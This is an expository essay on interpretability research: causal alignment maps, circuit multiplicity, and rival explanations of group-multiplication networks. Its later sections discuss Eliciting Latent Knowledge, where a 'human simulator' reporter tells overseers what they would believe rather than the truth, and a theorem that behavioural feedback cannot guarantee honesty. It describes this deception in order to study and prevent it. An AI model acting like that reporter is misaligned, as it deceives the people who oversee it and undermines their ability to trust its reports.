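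David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an automaton's rules also determine what it would have done from another state or with another input, and Putnam's labels for the rock don't cover those cases. Chalmers saw that requiring a physical system to match the rules in those cases was not enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could do so for automata without inputs. He therefore also required each part of a computation's state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system.

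The theorem meets the demand about what would have happened, at least for the swaps it covers. Under the map, the network gives the algorithm's answer for every input and for every value copied from another run. The theorem does not cover activations that no run could produce, so an opponent could still ask about those. It meets the demand for separate parts only formally. Each variable has its own coordinate, but that coordinate can depend on every neuron in the layer, through a function chosen with the algorithm in mind. Someone who agrees with Chalmers can require parts that the network has independently of the algorithm, such as its neurons, as the constructive definition does. In the "p and q" network, though, that requirement rules out an algorithm that one small rotation reveals.

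### Maps that a computer can learn

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and only chooses which ones go with each variable. The linear map is the one DAS uses. The non-linear map is a small neural network that can be run backwards, and adding layers makes it more complex.

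They began with the task of comparing two equalities, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the two equalities are easy to find early in the network and hard to find later. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. On networks with random weights, the most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80 percent.

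One algorithm, which copies the first item into a variable and does everything else in one step, had an IIA near 50 percent with every kind of map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. To find out why, the researchers trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 swaps, and it fitted them with over 99 percent accuracy. When they trained it on 1.28 million, its accuracy never rose above 55 percent, even on the training data. The map probably had too little capacity for the very complicated function in the proof.

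These networks could have been using several algorithms at once, so the most informative experiment starts from networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where each letter stands for whether two items are equal. This is the same as "b and (a or c)", so there are two natural algorithms with different intermediate values. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the values "a and b" and "b and c" in particular neurons of its second layer. In that layer, identity and linear maps scored close to 100 percent for this algorithm and only about 75 percent for the other. When they trained a network on the other algorithm instead, the scores reversed, with about 65 percent for the first algorithm. Non-linear maps removed nearly all of the difference in both cases, so their scores no longer showed which algorithm the researchers had built in.

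They also tested Pythia language models on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100 percent IIA on models of all four sizes when their weights were random. IIA was lower on the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task, than on the same models before training. In IIA tests the map supplies the activation after each swap, so a complex map can make a network produce the right name even if the network never does so on its own.

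The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100 percent at every checkpoint, including the one before training. Maps with one or two layers scored perfectly only later in training. Linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's own and came close to perfect only on the fully trained model. The complexity a map needs does seem to reflect what the model has learned.

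### Which maps to allow

Allowing only linear maps is the simplest remedy, and it worked in the experiment with known algorithms. But it assumes that networks store variables along straight lines, and there are known exceptions. Sutter and colleagues cite recurrent networks that store sequences in ways no linear map can read. One of their networks may also have changed its encoding during training. For the algorithm with "a and b" and "b and c", linear maps scored higher and then lower in the last two layers, while non-linear maps stayed near perfect. They hypothesize that the network kept the two values but began to store them non-linearly. If so, someone using only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network had stopped computing them.

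Linear maps can also mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024) that swapping values along a learned direction can change a network's answer by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use for the task. Suppose a unit c is 1 when a property is present and −1 when it is absent, and the output is on when c + 3b is positive. The unit b is always 0, so c decides the output. A third unit, a, always equals c but affects nothing. If DAS searches only a and b, it can pick the direction in which both rise together. When we copy the value along that direction from a run with the property into a run without it, a goes from −1 to 0 and b from 0 to 1. Then c + 3b is −1 + 3 = 2, and the output turns on. The reverse swap turns it off, so IIA is 100 percent, although neither a nor b determines the output in an ordinary run.

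Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, and that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. Atticus Geiger, a lead author of the paper that introduced DAS, co-wrote both the criticism and the reply. Sutter and colleagues note that the answer depends partly on which definition of causality one accepts. Both sides can agree that, in the example, the swap controls the output and the network doesn't normally control it that way. To learn what the vault's predictor relies on, one needs to know how the network normally controls the output, and a perfect IIA does not establish that. One can check by measuring whether the part of the direction that moves the output, here b, varies at all in ordinary runs.

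Another remedy is to allow complex maps but penalize complexity, so that an extra layer is justified only if it improves accuracy. Researchers who train probes faced the same choice. Some tested how much a probe could simply memorize, and others plotted accuracy against complexity or measured how concisely the probe could encode the property. Sutter and colleagues say these proposals never settled the question, and they know of no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. They advise deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant variables are linear.

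Researchers can test a map on new inputs without penalizing its complexity. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in the map's training data. When the researchers tested on names absent from that data, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random 410-million-parameter model, even using complex maps. For the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100 percent and linear ones did reasonably well. The map for the random model had apparently depended on the particular names.

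This test separates a model that can do the task from one that cannot, but choosing between two algorithms for a model that can do it is harder. In the experiment with known algorithms, the test inputs were new random numbers, and non-linear maps still scored nearly as well for the algorithm the network had not been trained to use as for the one it had.

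## When do two explanations count as the same explanation?

Sutter and colleagues counted "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" as two algorithms, although their outputs always match, so they could ask which one they had built into a network. Someone who cares only about outputs would count the two as one explanation, and that question would not arise.

Every claim that an explanation is unique depends on which differences we decide matter. For example, the theorem on sparse dictionaries guarantees a unique dictionary only if we ignore the order and scale of its entries. Similarly, unstable latents that lie in one stable subspace count as a single finding if we care only about the subspace.

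### One theory of mechanics or two?

Physicists have two standard ways of writing down classical mechanics. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and moving with velocity v. Lagrange's version starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy,

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

and a general rule turns this into the equation of motion, mass times acceleration = −kx. Hamilton's version replaces velocity with momentum p and starts from the total energy,

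H = p²/2m + ½kx²

Hamilton's version gives two linked equations, in which position x changes at the rate p/m and momentum p changes at the rate −kx. Since p = mv, substituting one equation into the other gives Lagrange's result, so any measurement of the spring fits both versions or neither.

Philosophers disagree about whether Lagrange's and Hamilton's versions of classical mechanics are one theory. The rule p = mv translates between Lagrange's velocities and Hamilton's momenta, which suggests that they are. Jill North argued in 2009 that they are not, because Hamilton's version ascribes less mathematical structure to the space of possible states. Erik Curiel later defended Lagrange's version as the true form of classical mechanics. Thomas Barrett has argued that the answer depends on how one states the two theories precisely. The translation also requires each momentum to match exactly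 one velocity, which fails for some systems that Lagrange's version can describe.

Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it fits a rival equally well. Sometimes a new observation would decide between the two, but no observation of a spring could decide between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. This is a problem only if they are rival theories. If they are one theory in two notations, the evidence doesn't leave a choice between theories. How much underdetermination there is therefore depends on what counts as the same theory or, for a neural network, the same explanation.

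### Comparing explanations by the networks that fit them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. They say a network implements an explanation if the explanation abstracts one of the network's circuits under an allowed alignment map and gives nearly the same outputs.

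In the XOR example, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" are equivalent if the allowed maps can swap the labels 0 and 1, since any network that implements one then implements the other. Algorithms A and B are not equivalent, because the network in Méloux and colleagues' appendix implements A but not B, even though their showcase network implements both. Sun and Toneva interpret the non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found as different explanations that share an implementation.

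Two sets of implementations rarely match exactly, so Sun and Toneva measure the distance between them. They find the distance from each implementation of either explanation to the nearest implementation of the other, and take the largest of these distances. They also define the compression of an explanation as the greatest distance between two of its implementations. An explanation that leaves many details open has high compression.

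Whether two explanations count as the same depends on which maps are allowed. If only one map is allowed and a network is treated as its own explanation, that network is the explanation's only implementation. If every map is allowed, a theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that nearly every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, so all those algorithms become equivalent.

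Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva built a test, called Congruity, that uses samples. It compares two networks without anyone having to explain either one. For each network, the test alters components outside the circuit for the task, which should produce variants that still do the task in the same way. It then checks whether a variant of the first network is closer to another variant of the first or to a variant of the second. Two variants are close if a linear function can map the hidden activations of one to those of the other with little error.

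If the two networks share an explanation, the result should be a coin toss. If they don't, the variant from the same network should be closer nearly every time. The test runs n rounds, comparing in both directions in each round, and counts the number s of comparisons in which the variant from the same network is closer:

score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the variant from the same network is closer about half the time, as it would be by chance, s is about n and the score is near 1. If it is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0.

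The test needs a circuit, because someone has to decide which components lie outside it. One model can have circuits that share only 4 percent of their edges, so the choice of circuit might affect the score.

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect activations to explanations. In simplified form, the first is

distance between explanations ≥ (distance between activations − slack) / (1 + stretch)

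where the slack covers differences in the networks' outputs and errors in summarizing their activations, and the stretch says how strongly a small change in a circuit can change the activations. Very different activations therefore imply different explanations. The bound in the other direction is weaker:

distance between explanations ≤ distance between activations + slack + compression of both explanations

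Similar activations guarantee little when the explanations leave much unspecified. A third result is that the test will usually distinguish different explanations, except when variants of one network differ widely from each other or a variant of the second network happens to resemble the first. The researchers call similar activations necessary and sufficient for equivalence, but that holds only with these qualifications and under several assumptions about the circuits.

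They first tried the test on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, then compiled each into a transformer and made 100 variants of each. Pairs with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

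They then turned to IOI, the task with John and Mary. Earlier researchers had reported one circuit for GPT-2 small and medium and a different one for Pythia models of all sizes. The similarity scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work, but every pair thought to share an algorithm also came from the same family, so shared training data and architecture could have produced some of the similarity. A stronger test would include two models from one family that are known to solve the task differently.

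The last experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it labels parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens and significantly higher for sentence-ending punctuation and closing brackets, which were expected to depend mostly on grammar. This experiment had no known answer to check the result against.

### Are rival circuits interchangeable?

Two other studies from 2026 asked whether circuits that look different do the same thing, and reached opposite answers.

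| | Bayat Makou and colleagues (June) | *Explanation Multiplicity* (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | copying a token from earlier in the prompt | IOI |
| What varied | how common the tokens are | seven choices made by the analyst |
| Circuits compared | 75 | 3,218 distinct circuits from 7,561 settings |
| Edges in common | 37 to 79 percent, depending on the model | 4 percent for the median pair |
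| Circuit accuracy | at least 80 percent of the model's, above 70 million parameters | 51 to 95 percent, rising with circuit size |
| Same prompts right or wrong | 78 to 93 percent, above 70 million parameters | 60 percent |

Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training text. They searched for circuits three times in each band and three times in a mixture of all four. Edge overlap was 1 to 3 percentage points higher between circuits from the same band than between circuits from different bands, and the circuits for rarer tokens were larger. On this evidence alone, one might conclude that the models copy rare and common tokens differently.

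They tested this by taking the edges common to all five conditions and adding the edges found in only one band. The added edges raised accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own. Except in the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuit's gain over the common edges. The researchers also copied the full model's activations from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. They call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

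A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a real difference. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six of the ten, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In those six, circuits for the two rules shared 21 percent of their edges, compared with 79 percent for repeated searches on one rule, and edges specific to one rule did not contribute to the other.

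However, the circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on common tokens scored 72 percent on rare ones, while circuits found on rare tokens scored 92 percent on common ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-token circuits being larger. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found that edges transferred well across frequency bands, but its rare-token circuits were not consistently larger.

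*Explanation Multiplicity*, by Ajay Pravin Mahale, starts from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Two competent analysts who study the same system with the same tool should file compatible accounts. Mahale varied the discovery objective, type of ablation, altered prompts that supply replacement values, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt template and random seed, taking every option from published code. He fixed the analysis plan in advance. Of 15,840 settings, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and a fixed program turned each one into a short statement about which layers matter and how widely the circuit is spread.

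Two randomly chosen settings gave different statements 73 percent of the time. Forty-one percent of settings gave the most common statement, which placed the behavior in the early layers, and 28 percent gave the next most common, which placed it in the late layers. With circuit size held fixed and statements naming only the layers, two settings still gave different statements 27 percent of the time.

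Mahale also tested whether these circuits are interchangeable. Interchangeable circuits should get the same prompts right. Two circuits agreed on 60 percent of prompts, but that is barely more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.015. He concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

Differences in how well the circuits performed the task probably explain much of the gap between the studies. In Mahale's data, 2,492 of the 7,561 settings produced a circuit of only ten edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51 percent, roughly chance for a choice between two names. Two circuits whose answers are random will agree about half the time and have a kappa near zero, whatever the model does. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, compared circuits that did most of the task.

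Kappa is also hard to interpret for good circuits. The most accurate circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* were right about 95 percent of the time and agreed on about 92 percent of prompts. Two circuits that made unrelated errors on 5 percent of prompts would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent. The observed agreement is close to that, so the real circuits' errors fall on mostly different prompts, but this is little evidence about whether they get the other 90 percent right in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement in a similar range.

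Bayat Makou and colleagues also mainly used one search method and one type of ablation, while Mahale varied both. Different ablations can test for different parts of a computation, so some of his circuits may explain different parts rather than be rival explanations of the same part. IOI may also combine several tasks, whereas copying is closer to a single task. Mahale's statements are about where a computation happens, which can change even when the algorithm does not.

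*Explanation Multiplicity* therefore gives strong evidence that an analyst's choices can change the published account, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 small contains many different mechanisms. Comparing circuits of equal size and high accuracy would be a fairer test of whether it does. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it as of August.

### Three accounts of one small network

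The best-known dispute over whether two explanations are the same began in 2023 and concerned networks with one hidden layer that researchers had trained to combine permutations. A permutation of five items is a way of reordering them, and there are 120. The network receives two permutations and has to output the single one that has the same effect as applying one after the other. The 120 permutations and this operation form a mathematical group called S5.

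Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the network with representation theory, which assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. For rotations, for example, the matrix for 20 degrees times the matrix for 30 degrees is the matrix for 50 degrees. On their account, the network looks up matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and gives the highest score to the permutation whose matrix matches the product. Two such sets of matrices explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. The researchers also reported that they found the matrices in the weights and the product in the hidden layer, and that ablating these parts destroyed performance.

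Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. On their account, each neuron tests a property of the answer, such as whether the combined permutation sends item 1 to place 5. The permutations that do this form a coset, which is a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the full group. The permutation applied first sends item 1 to some place, and the neuron gives that place a number from −4 to 4. The permutation applied second moves some place to place 5, and the neuron gives that place its number with the opposite sign. The two numbers cancel exactly when the places match, which is when the combined permutation sends item 1 to place 5. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of item and place, identify the permutation.

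Stander and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all the neurons of 128 networks trained on S5. In 126 of the networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged. They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well, and they found no sign that the hidden layer multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They concluded more generally that more than one theory can fit the same observations.

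Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that explains both sets of observations. For S5, imagine five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each permutation has a 4-by-4 matrix that shuffles these vectors exactly as the permutation shuffles the five items. A neuron's input weight for permutation g is then, up to scale,

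a · ρ(g)b

where ρ(g) is the matrix for g, b is one of the five vectors and a is a fixed direction. This is a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. But ρ(g)b is always one of the five vectors, so the weight takes at most five values, one for each place the item can go. That is the coset pattern. Wu and colleagues prove that a set of weights has this form exactly when it has both of the properties that the earlier teams reported.

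The two original accounts are different explanations, whereas Lagrange's and Hamilton's versions might be one explanation in two notations. Some functions on the group have the matrix property but not the coset property, and others have the coset property but not the matrix property. Every trained network that Wu and colleagues examined had both, so examining those networks could not show that either property was the right one to report. Neither original account explained how the neurons work together. In the new account, each pair of vectors has one neuron, or a few that act as one. This also explains why networks in the 2023 results learned one set of 4-by-4 matrices far more often than another of the same size. The first set needs 25 neurons and the second needs 100, because the smallest set of vectors that the first can shuffle has five members, while the smallest that the second can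 shuffle has ten.

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof of accuracy. A program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and measures the right answer's lead over the other answers. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the largest possible difference, the real network must be right. The idealized network is so symmetric that one run is enough to check it, while the obvious method requires running the real network on all 14,400 pairs.

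The researchers trained 100 networks on S5. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, while checking every pair took 2.20. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. Many networks in that half did not fit the explanation, for instance because the direction a varied from neuron to neuron. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, though the researchers say their translation of the coset account into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

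Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew could not fit the coset account. The results were in the same direction as before, so those interventions were weak evidence for cosets. The proofs are better evidence where they succeed, but they cover about half of the networks, all trained on one group.

Other researchers have since asked why training produces this structure. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) derives it from the fact that training tends to maximize the right answer's lead over the others. The derivation predicts that each neuron ends up using a single set of matrices, and the neurons in the paper's experiments did so by the end of training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies the same question for a simplified training procedure, in which the network sees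 every pair of elements and learns the direction of its weights before their scale.

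## What if explanations agree on the training data and differ on new inputs?

The tests so far mostly compare explanations on inputs like those that researchers used to find them. Two explanations can agree on all of these inputs and disagree on the next one. For example, mark some points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, so that no three lines cross at the same spot. With one point the disc stays in 1 piece, and with two, three, four and five points the lines cut it into 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces. Two rules fit these numbers:

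Rule 1: 2^(n − 1)

Rule 2: 1 + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24

| Points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Rule 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |

The true number for six points is 31. If a network has learned the first five cases, we can't tell from its answers to them which rule it uses, but we can give it the sixth and compare its answer with a drawing.

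The owner of the diamond vault cannot do the same. In the situations people understand well enough to use for training, they can already tell whether the diamond is there, so learning what the predictor knows helps them little. They need the predictor's knowledge for plans they cannot understand. The owner can compare the predicted video with the real one afterwards, but the two will also match after a well-hidden theft, so a match doesn't show that the diamond is still there.

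### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues call the honest reporter the direct translator and the imitating one the human simulator. The translator converts the predictor's internal values into human terms, as in the first section. The simulator ignores those values and answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video so far, the actions and the predicted video. When asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the two reporters answer as follows.

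| Situation | Predicted video | Person's belief | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| Clumsy theft | empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| Theft with a perfect fake | diamond | yes | no | yes |

People label only cases they are sure of, so the training data contain the first two kinds of situation but not the third. The reporters give the same answers on these data, so they have the same loss. If a hidden theft is included with the wrong label, the simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

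One could try to get correct labels for harder cases. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault by hand, tries to fool other people and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits one. An observer who thinks of three others will miss the trick, and so will a reporter that copies this observer. But a reporter that copies a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, would match the operator's labels and still fail on tricks that no person would understand.

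### Can a penalty pick out the honest reporter?

Since the answers don't separate the reporters, Christiano and colleagues consider penalties on how a reporter works inside.

A penalty on complexity seems to favor the translator, which needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the translator's size depends on how the predictor reasons. If the predictor reasons about solid objects, a short function may be enough to count the people in a room. If it reasons about molecules, the function gets longer, and it gets longer still for atoms or fields. At some point the function may be longer than a model of human reasoning, whose size doesn't depend on the predictor, even for a reporter that answers only one kind of question.

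A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. The translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator has to work out answers from the video. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, even looking up an answer could be slow. The simulator only has to work out answers well enough to match the labels, and if the training cases are fairly easy, that takes a fixed amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues think this penalty is more promising than the one on complexity, because someone might design training cases that make simulation slow.

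*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also discusses penalizing a reporter for how far into the predictor's computation it has to look. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has predicted the video. A third reporter can answer earlier than either by saying that the diamond is safe as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be there or that a person will believe so. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. It is then clear what people will believe before it is clear whether the theft happens, so this reporter says "safe" straight away.

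Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers on different inputs. If two thefts are nearly identical but only one leaves a visible clue, a reporter that mentions only the theft with the clue looks suspicious. But a dishonest reporter can take the checks into account and give false answers that pass them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such answers always exist, because otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. They don't know whether finding them would take more computation than answering honestly, and they describe their argument as far from conclusive.

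None of these cases shows that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The researchers wanted a method that works however training shapes the predictor, so they rejected a proposal if they found one plausible way it could fail. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50 percent.

### A theorem about learning honesty from feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem of the two reporters as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose variables include facts about the world, the agent's decisions and its reward. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns from the labels. Even if every label is right, the model might learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These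 predictions differ when code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Let Y be whether the code is correct, E the engineer's best guess and D the model's answer. The reward is 1 when D equals E and 0 otherwise. An honest model answers with the value of Y to which it assigns the highest probability. A model that always answers with E is an evaluation simulator, which generalizes the human simulator to any source of feedback.

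The proof assumes that the engineer makes no mistakes on the training data, so "match Y" and "match E" have the same best answers there. A model that gives the best answers for "match E" on every possible input therefore also gets a perfect training score for "match Y". A training method that may return any model with optimal training answers may return this one, which is wrong wherever the engineer is wrong. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every model with optimal answers is an evaluation simulator.

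They conclude that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem doesn't give a probability of failure, and it assumes that the training method doesn't favor one agent over another that does equally well in training. Real training methods do. Penalizing large weights, for example, favors some networks over others with identical answers, and this bias might happen to favor honesty. The counterexamples of Christiano and colleagues give reasons not to rely on that.

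The other assumptions mostly make honesty easier to achieve. The agent and the developers share the same set of variables, so nobody has to translate from points in space to "inside the vault". Every question is about the value of one variable, the agent is never wrong about what it observes, and the evaluator has a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only because it lacks information. If correct feedback doesn't guarantee honesty under these conditions, it is hard to see why it would without them. The result about learnable mistakes requires further assumptions, including that the agent's answer affects only its reward.

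### The same output for a different reason

The reporters show that an explanation can fail on a new input in two ways. It may no longer predict the output, or it may no longer describe how the network produces the output. Many tests check only for the first. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies the explanations that language models give of their own answers, calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer slightly changed questions. The test compares the observer's guesses with and without the explanation. An explanation could pass this test and still be wrong about how the model reaches its answers.

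In a comment under his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano gives a minimal example: a circuit that outputs 1 if A or B is on. Suppose A was on and B was off in every case studied so far. On a new input where only B is on, the circuit still outputs 1, as expected, but A did not cause it.

His second example is a test for prime numbers, which checks whether x^n and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. They always do if n is prime, but they also do for every x when n is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Numbers like this, called Carmichael numbers, are rare. The test gives the same output for 561 as for a prime, but for a different reason, and a small change to the test can tell the two apart.

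Christiano writes that in every case he knows of where an output has two clearly distinct mechanisms, some efficient procedure can tell which one produced it. He asked for counterexamples and said he had no formal account of why this should be true in general. The procedure may also be hard to find. If someone scrambles the circuit for "A or B" to hide its parts, unscrambling it would separate the two cases, but a person who has only the scrambled version may not know how to unscramble it.

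Ramana Kumar objected that even a check on mechanisms could approve the wrong cases. A mechanistic explanation of the predictor's forecasts describes its weights, not the vault. People might call one part of the explanation "objects stay where they are", but that part may be a group of circuits that only acts like such a rule on the training data. On a new input, the same circuits could run in the same way and forecast a diamond when the real one is gone and a fake sits on the pedestal. The check could then approve the forecast, because the explanation would still correctly describe how the predictor produced it.

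Christiano replied that he wanted to see a concrete example but could not find one, and that he tentatively thought it can't happen. He asked what would be happening in the vault and what kind of circuit would treat it like an undisturbed diamond. He also needed only one explanation of the training data to fail on a theft, which is the idea behind his rule for sub-explanations.

Whether the two cases can share a mechanism depends on what the predictor has to forecast. If it only forecasts the next minute of a pedestal that looks undisturbed, nothing inside it needs to distinguish the diamond from the fake. If it also correctly forecasts that the fake will crack under a hammer, something in its computation has to differ between the two cases. Kumar's scenario is therefore most plausible when the theft affects nothing the predictor forecasts, but then it is doubtful that the predictor knows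 about the theft at all.

### Simplified models that fail outside their data

Explanations leave details out, and some details matter only on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The transformers had to choose the closing bracket that matched an earlier opening one. They learned to do this almost perfectly, even for arrangements not in the training data, but were right about 75 percent of the time when the nesting went deeper than in training.

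The network's second layer finds the matching bracket by comparing lists of numbers that represent the brackets. Researchers often reduce such lists to the few directions in which they vary most, because a person can then plot and interpret them. Friedman and colleagues chose these directions using 1,000 training sequences and ran the network with only the reduced lists. With as few as four directions, the reduced version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar ones, the original still did almost perfectly, but the reduced version often disagreed with it. The reduced lists seemed to keep coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones that the network needs for new cases.

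Another simplification made the second layer attend to only one earlier bracket at a time, which is close to what it does anyway. This version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who trusted it would overestimate how well the network generalizes, whereas the reduced lists would lead them to underestimate it.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one attention head, which seems to copy words from earlier in the code, 75 percent of the predictions on repeated words stayed the same in Java, but as few as 61 percent did in programming languages that were not in the training data. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

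More recent work finds the same problem with circuits in larger models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared variants of the same task in 136 pairs. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. One task gives the model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what a particular box contains. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first item recovered 93 percent of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but 27 percent on questions about the eighth item. Circuits for neighboring positions shared more edges than circuits for distant ones, so the mechanism may change gradually along the list.

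Searching on more varied data does not solve this. A search on a mix of box questions and arithmetic in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 means matching the full model. A circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, worse than having no circuit. Nearly all the mixed circuit's edges came from the circuits found on each task separately, and only 28 percent belonged to both, so the search had combined two mechanisms, which was not apparent from the high scores.

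This would also affect anyone looking for the normal reason behind the vault's forecasts. If the network uses two mechanisms in the training situations, the "normal reason" may combine both, and a new input that triggers either one will look normal. The researchers suggest grouping the examples by which edges matter most for each, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which still need testing.

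### What access to the internals could add

The impossibility theorem applies to methods that cannot distinguish two agents that give the same answers on the training data. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use feedback from interpretability methods, which might tell such agents apart.

An intervention could distinguish the two reporters without any new situations. On a training input where the diamond is safe, we could hold the video so far, the actions and the predicted video fixed, and change the predictor's internal values so that they place the diamond outside the vault. The simulator would still answer "yes" because it reads only the three things we held fixed, while the translator would read the changed values and answer "no". The reporters would then disagree despite agreeing on every ordinary training input, much as the two adding networks in the first section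 gave the same sums until someone swapped their hidden values.

This intervention requires knowing which internal states of the predictor represent the diamond's position, but an unrestricted alignment map can find such states in almost any network. The intervention may also put the predictor in a state it never reaches in training, and the reporter's response to that state may differ from its response during a real theft.

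There is some evidence that causal information about a network helps predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model's answers would be correct on tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the model has computed the key variables of an algorithm for the task, and the other uses the values of those variables. On inputs unlike the original data, both did better than methods that ignored which features play a causal role. Both methods predict whether answers are right, which is easier to check than whether a predictor knows something it doesn't show.

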